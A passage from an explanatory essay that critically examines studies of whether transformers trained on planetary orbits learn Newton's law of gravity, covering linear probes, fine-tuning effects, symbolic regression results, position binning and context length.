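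The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states. Its copies also did poorly on an easier version of the test, in which they had already seen two labelled points from each test orbit.

A network can score low on this probe and still have learned something useful from its original training. Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to the board game Othello, where it measures whether predictions match for identical boards and whether they differ for different boards. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, and one trained on game records scored 0.70 and 0.62. Yet the trained transformer was much better at learning to judge which colour had more pieces, with an accuracy of 96% against 75%. The orbit test needs the same comparison with an untrained transformer.

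### Force arrows and force laws

The team next fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force vector at 1% of the moments and had the model predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, while an oracle that averaged the force vectors from the two labelled moments with the most similar states did well.

The bad arrows are weaker evidence about gravity than they seem. The team scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit had a length of 1, which removes the effect of the masses. Earth's orbit is nearly circular, so its arrow always has a length of about 1 and points at the Sun. Drawing it requires only the planet's position, which a forecaster would need even if it had learned only Kepler's ellipses. The bad arrows therefore suggest that fine-tuning failed to use the positions, regardless of what the network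 had learned about forces.

To predict the size of the force, the team fine-tuned the transformer on 9,000 simulated systems, then applied symbolic regression to its predictions for others. Symbolic regression is a computer search for a short formula that fits well, built from variables, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. The resulting equation is a global explanation that a scientist can compare directly with a known law. An importance ranking of mass and distance couldn't distinguish an inverse-square law from an inverse-cube law.

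| Predictions fitted | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Oracle, all five samples | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Transformer, sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Transformer, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Transformer, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Transformer, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Transformer, sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, which they call a galaxy. But the samples are five random draws of 1,000 points from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. A single function can't follow different laws in random draws from the same data. The formulas more likely differ because no short formula fits the predictions, so the search finds a different coincidental match each time.

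The formulas support this reading. If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, it is at most 0.001 for every simulated planet, so the formula for sample 2 is a constant, 0.5403. The formulas for samples 3 and 4 take the sine of an expression containing 1/m₁, which ranges from a thousand to ten million, so a tiny change in mass can change the result to any value in its range. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, even when there is no rule to find, so each formula needs a measure of how well it fits, which Vafa and colleagues don't give.

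### Masses that leave no trace

The oracle also had the unfair advantage of receiving the masses, while the transformer received only positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit in these simulations, because every star is at least 500 times as heavy as any of its planets and the planets don't pull on one another. The planets' masses span a factor of 10,000, so two planets could follow practically the same path around the same star but experience forces that differ by that factor.

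A network forecasting the planet's path needs its acceleration, Gm₂/r², which doesn't depend on the planet's mass, m₁. Even a network that used Newton's equations perfectly wouldn't need to infer m₁, and would have no good way to do so. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by adding two labelled moments from each test system to the fine-tuning data. The transformer could in principle infer the missing mass from those, but that is much harder than the oracle's task.

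In their second, fairer experiment, they trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, both orbiting their common centre of mass. The bodies' distances from that centre give the ratio of the masses, and their acceleration gives the total. Symbolic regression still produced the wrong law, F ∝ m₁/exp(r), which is the paper's best evidence that the fine-tuned network doesn't follow Newton's law.

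Some sequences contain very little information about gravity. If two bodies are 20 AU apart and have a combined mass of 0.01 solar masses, gravity changes their separation by about 0.05 AU, or three to four bins, over ten years of weekly readings, which is about the length of a sequence. A clearer test would measure the acceleration instead of the force, and only in systems where it shifts the positions by many bins.

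### What fine-tuning does to the network

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a fine-tuned network may no longer compute what the original did. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit test on a transformer of the same size. With the weights frozen, the output of a linear probe on one of the later layers had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After the whole network was fine-tuned, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the true force. The planet's speed and distance from the star had also become harder to read from the altered layers.

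The fine-tuning data in this experiment contained only stars of one solar mass, so the network could lose whatever mattered only for other stars. Vafa and colleagues' solar-system test had the same limitation, but their formulas came from 9,000 systems with many different stars. The result therefore explains the inaccurate force vectors in the solar-system test better than it explains the incorrect formulas.

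The linear probe didn't recover Newton's law either. When Internò and colleagues applied symbolic regression to its outputs, they got 1/r² plus a leftover term that depends on distance and the star's mass. In Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r², so doubling the star's mass doubles the force at every distance. The frozen network apparently contains roughly the right dependence on distance, but the formula doesn't show that the network combines distance with mass correctly.

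Fine-tuning can also err in the other direction, by overstating what a network had already learned. Internò and colleagues tested networks that made poor forecasts of a simulated supernova. A linear probe for the gas's internal energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2, but full fine-tuning reached 0.71. The fine-tuned network had evidently used the new labels to learn something the original had not.

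Vafa and colleagues might reply that they weren't trying to describe the original weights. They define a foundation model, meaning one that people adapt to many tasks, as a learning procedure, and ask what it learns from new data. Their results suggest that this transformer is a poor starting point for learning about forces, but don't establish how it forecasts orbits, which a scientist would need to know to explain those forecasts.

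### Bins, noise and memory

Liu and colleagues first examined how the transformer represents the bins. Each bin is an arbitrary label with its own list of 768 numbers, which starts out random, so the network has to learn from the data that bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other. Using the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, they fitted a linear probe to predict each bin's coordinate from its list. The R² was about 0.86. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, that leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn.

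Liu and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they call the poor map "a deal breaker" on the grounds that gravity depends on distance. The network's forecast errors are far smaller than 11 AU, so it must recover positions in some less direct form. Internò and colleagues could also read the force from a later layer of a similar network.

To find out what makes a good map, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on sine waves with different numbers of bins, V, and training readings, D. The error in the map followed

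1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies this error by 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by 2.2. But the formula doesn't extend to large networks. For the 7,000 bins and 20 billion readings that Vafa and colleagues used, it gives an error of about one ten-millionth, while the measured error was 0.14. Liu and colleagues found that the gains from more data slowed sharply in larger runs, and they concluded that using fewer bins helps most. However, bins that are too wide make the forecasts coarse.

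Binning also obscures the effect of gravity for any method that uses only the last few positions. In one week, the Sun's pull shifts the Earth about 0.0145 AU from the straight line through its two previous weekly positions, and a bin is 0.0143 AU wide. At Jupiter's distance, the weekly shift is about a twenty-seventh of a bin. A network that receives rounded positions has to combine many of them to detect the orbit's curve at all, which favours fitting a whole orbit over calculating a force.

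Liu and colleagues' solution was to replace the bins with continuous coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than bins. Small errors build up when a network feeds its forecasts back in as inputs, and the simulated planet can fall into its star or fly away. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the past positions during training. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates gave more accurate forecasts than bins at every training size they tried. Without noise, bins could be more accurate when there was plenty of data, which probably explains Vafa and colleagues' result.

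The last change was to the context length, the number of past positions the network receives. The team trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities. The first set was the force and its two components. The second was the long and short semi-axes of the ellipse, and a vector that points along the long axis and shows how stretched the ellipse is. The table gives the R² from the best layer.

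| Quantities | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Between these two lengths, the scores changed steadily from one pattern to the other. Liu and colleagues call the network with a short memory Newtonian and the one with a long memory Keplerian.

The difference is large, since an R² of 0.9 leaves a hundred times as much variance unexplained as 0.999 does. But it is a difference of degree, because each network also contains a rough version of the other's quantities. Every simulated star has the same mass, so one position determines the force and two determine the ellipse. The short-memory network receives only four numbers, so a linear probe might recover the force fairly well even from an untrained network. As with the river networks, the missing control is to run the same probes before training.

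Limiting the model's context to two positions also assumes part of the answer. Liu and colleagues chose this limit because Newton's equation needs only a position and a velocity, which two successive positions supply. Longer contexts forecast better but would lead to the ellipse rather than Newton's law, and someone who didn't know the law might choose one for its accuracy. The Lorenz network showed a similar gap between forecasting skill and learned dynamics.

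Two positions also wouldn't be enough for the problem that Vafa and colleagues set, in which the stars range from 0.5 to 5 solar masses. Two positions show how fast a planet is moving, but it takes at least three to show how strongly its star is pulling. The short-memory network has learned the pull of only one star, so its encoded force can be used to test how gravity depends on distance (the r² in Newton's law), but not how it depends on the masses.

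### Transformers or the set-up

Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can learn to encode a force, so the failure Vafa and colleagues found doesn't apply to transformers in general. It is harder to say which part of the set-up caused the different results, because the two teams' simulations differ in the stars' masses, time steps and number of planets, as well as in the bins and context length.

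In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and the long memory, but their transformer predicted how a planet moves relative to its star. They also added a training term that encouraged the model's internal values for the same body to change predictably over time. They then fine-tuned the model on 25 force labels per orbit. Agreement between the predicted and true directions of the force, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.544, compared with 0.337 for a plain version. So the set-up matters even with bins, but the predicted directions were still often wrong. The comparison comes from a single training run of each version and relies on fine-tuning, which has the problems described above.

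Accuracy alone is also a poor guide to whether a model has learned gravity. In the transformer that used relative positions, the extra training term reduced the average squared error in position by 31% but increased the drift in angular momentum, which should stay constant along an orbit, by 60%.

Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues that made stronger assumptions about physics and recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data. The study used a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. Such a network has to calculate forces to predict motion, so symbolic regression can find a formula for them, whereas an ordinary transformer doesn't have to calculate forces at all.

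### A readable force may not be the one in use

Liu and colleagues' probes show that the short-memory network encodes the force, but not that its forecasts depend on it. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested whether forecasts depend on other quantities in small networks that predict the next state of simple physical systems. For a body orbiting under an inverse-square force, a linear probe could read angular momentum from the network's internal values with an R² of 0.99 and energy with an R² of 0.80. Liao and Cao then replaced the part of those values that the probe reads with its value from a different orbit and ran the network for one step. The resulting change in the forecast had almost no correlation with the change in angular momentum (0.04) or energy (−0.02).

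The force may still matter, because Newton's method needs the acceleration, whereas a network that receives the full position and velocity can find the next state without calculating energy or angular momentum. But the result does show that a probe can score highly on a quantity the network doesn't use. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports a related mismatch in a network that generates video. The layers where physical information was easiest to read were not the ones where added noise affected the output most.

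The same kind of edit would show whether the short-memory network uses the force it encodes. In Liu and colleagues' units, gravity puts the next position of a planet at distance 1 about 0.04 closer to the star than a straight line through its last two positions would. If the network uses the force, raising the probe's reading by 10% should move the predicted next position about 0.004 closer to the star, and random edits of the same size should not do this consistently. In the long-memory network, the same edit should have little effect, but an edit that lengthens the encoded ellipse should move the forecast onto a larger orbit. Only these results together would justify calling the short-memory network Newtonian and the long-memory network Keplerian.

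### What scores for past positions could show

Local explanations can help to distinguish the two strategies, because they score the positions that the network receives. For small time steps, Newton's equation gives the next position as

next ≈ 2 × latest − previous − Δt² × GM × latest / r³

where M is the star's mass, Δt is the time step and the star is at the origin. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, GM is 1 and Δt is 0.2, so the factor in front of the last term is 0.04. A network that follows this rule has a sensitivity of about 2 to the latest position, −1 to the one before and 0 to everything earlier.

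Other forecasting strategies would produce different sensitivities. If an orbit takes exactly 32 steps, a network could forecast perfectly by repeating the position from one orbit earlier. Its sensitivity would be 1 to that position and 0 to all the others. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would be sensitive to many of them. The scores could therefore show whether a network that receives a long history uses the older positions. They would show much less about a network that receives only two positions, since it has no older ones to use.

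Moving one past position alone creates a path that no planet follows, so in a network trained on perfect orbits the sensitivities may be partly arbitrary, as they were in the two-step temperature series. Training with noise largely removes this problem, because the network learns how to respond when a single position is off. But the noise also affects which strategy works best. Newton's rule doubles any error in the latest position and adds the error from the one before. At a noise level of 0.1, which gave Liu and colleagues their best forecasts, the combined error is typically about 0.22 in each coordinate, more than five times gravity's effect at distance 1. Fitting a curve to many noisy positions is much less affected by these errors, so the noise may have helped to produce the Keplerian network.

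The other difficulty is choosing a baseline for integrated gradients. The usual baseline of zeros would compare the planet's real position with one at the centre of its star, where r is zero and Newton's law gives an infinite force. An earlier point on the same orbit would be a more sensible baseline.

Even reliable scores wouldn't be enough to identify the law of gravity. Mass, distance and force aren't inputs, so they get no scores. Gravity appears only as a small departure from 2 and −1, the values for straight-line motion. For a planet at distance 1, the sensitivity is 2.08 to an outward shift in the latest position and 1.96 to a sideways shift. Many different force laws could produce those two numbers at that distance.

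The pattern across many forecasts is more informative. The departures at distance 2 are an eighth as large as at distance 1, as expected for an inverse-square force, whose rate of change is inversely proportional to the cube of distance. A researcher could collect these local sensitivity scores at many distances and use symbolic regression to fit a formula to them, which would serve as a global explanation. Unlike the formulas in Vafa and colleagues' paper, this one would describe the original forecaster rather than a fine-tuned version of it.

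A simple experiment could check the result without looking inside the network. A simulated planet would get a sudden push halfway through its record, and the network would then predict the next position. A forecaster that relies on the last two positions should be accurate again as soon as both were recorded after the push. One that fits an ellipse to the whole record should keep making errors for much longer, because most of the positions it fits come from the orbit before the push.
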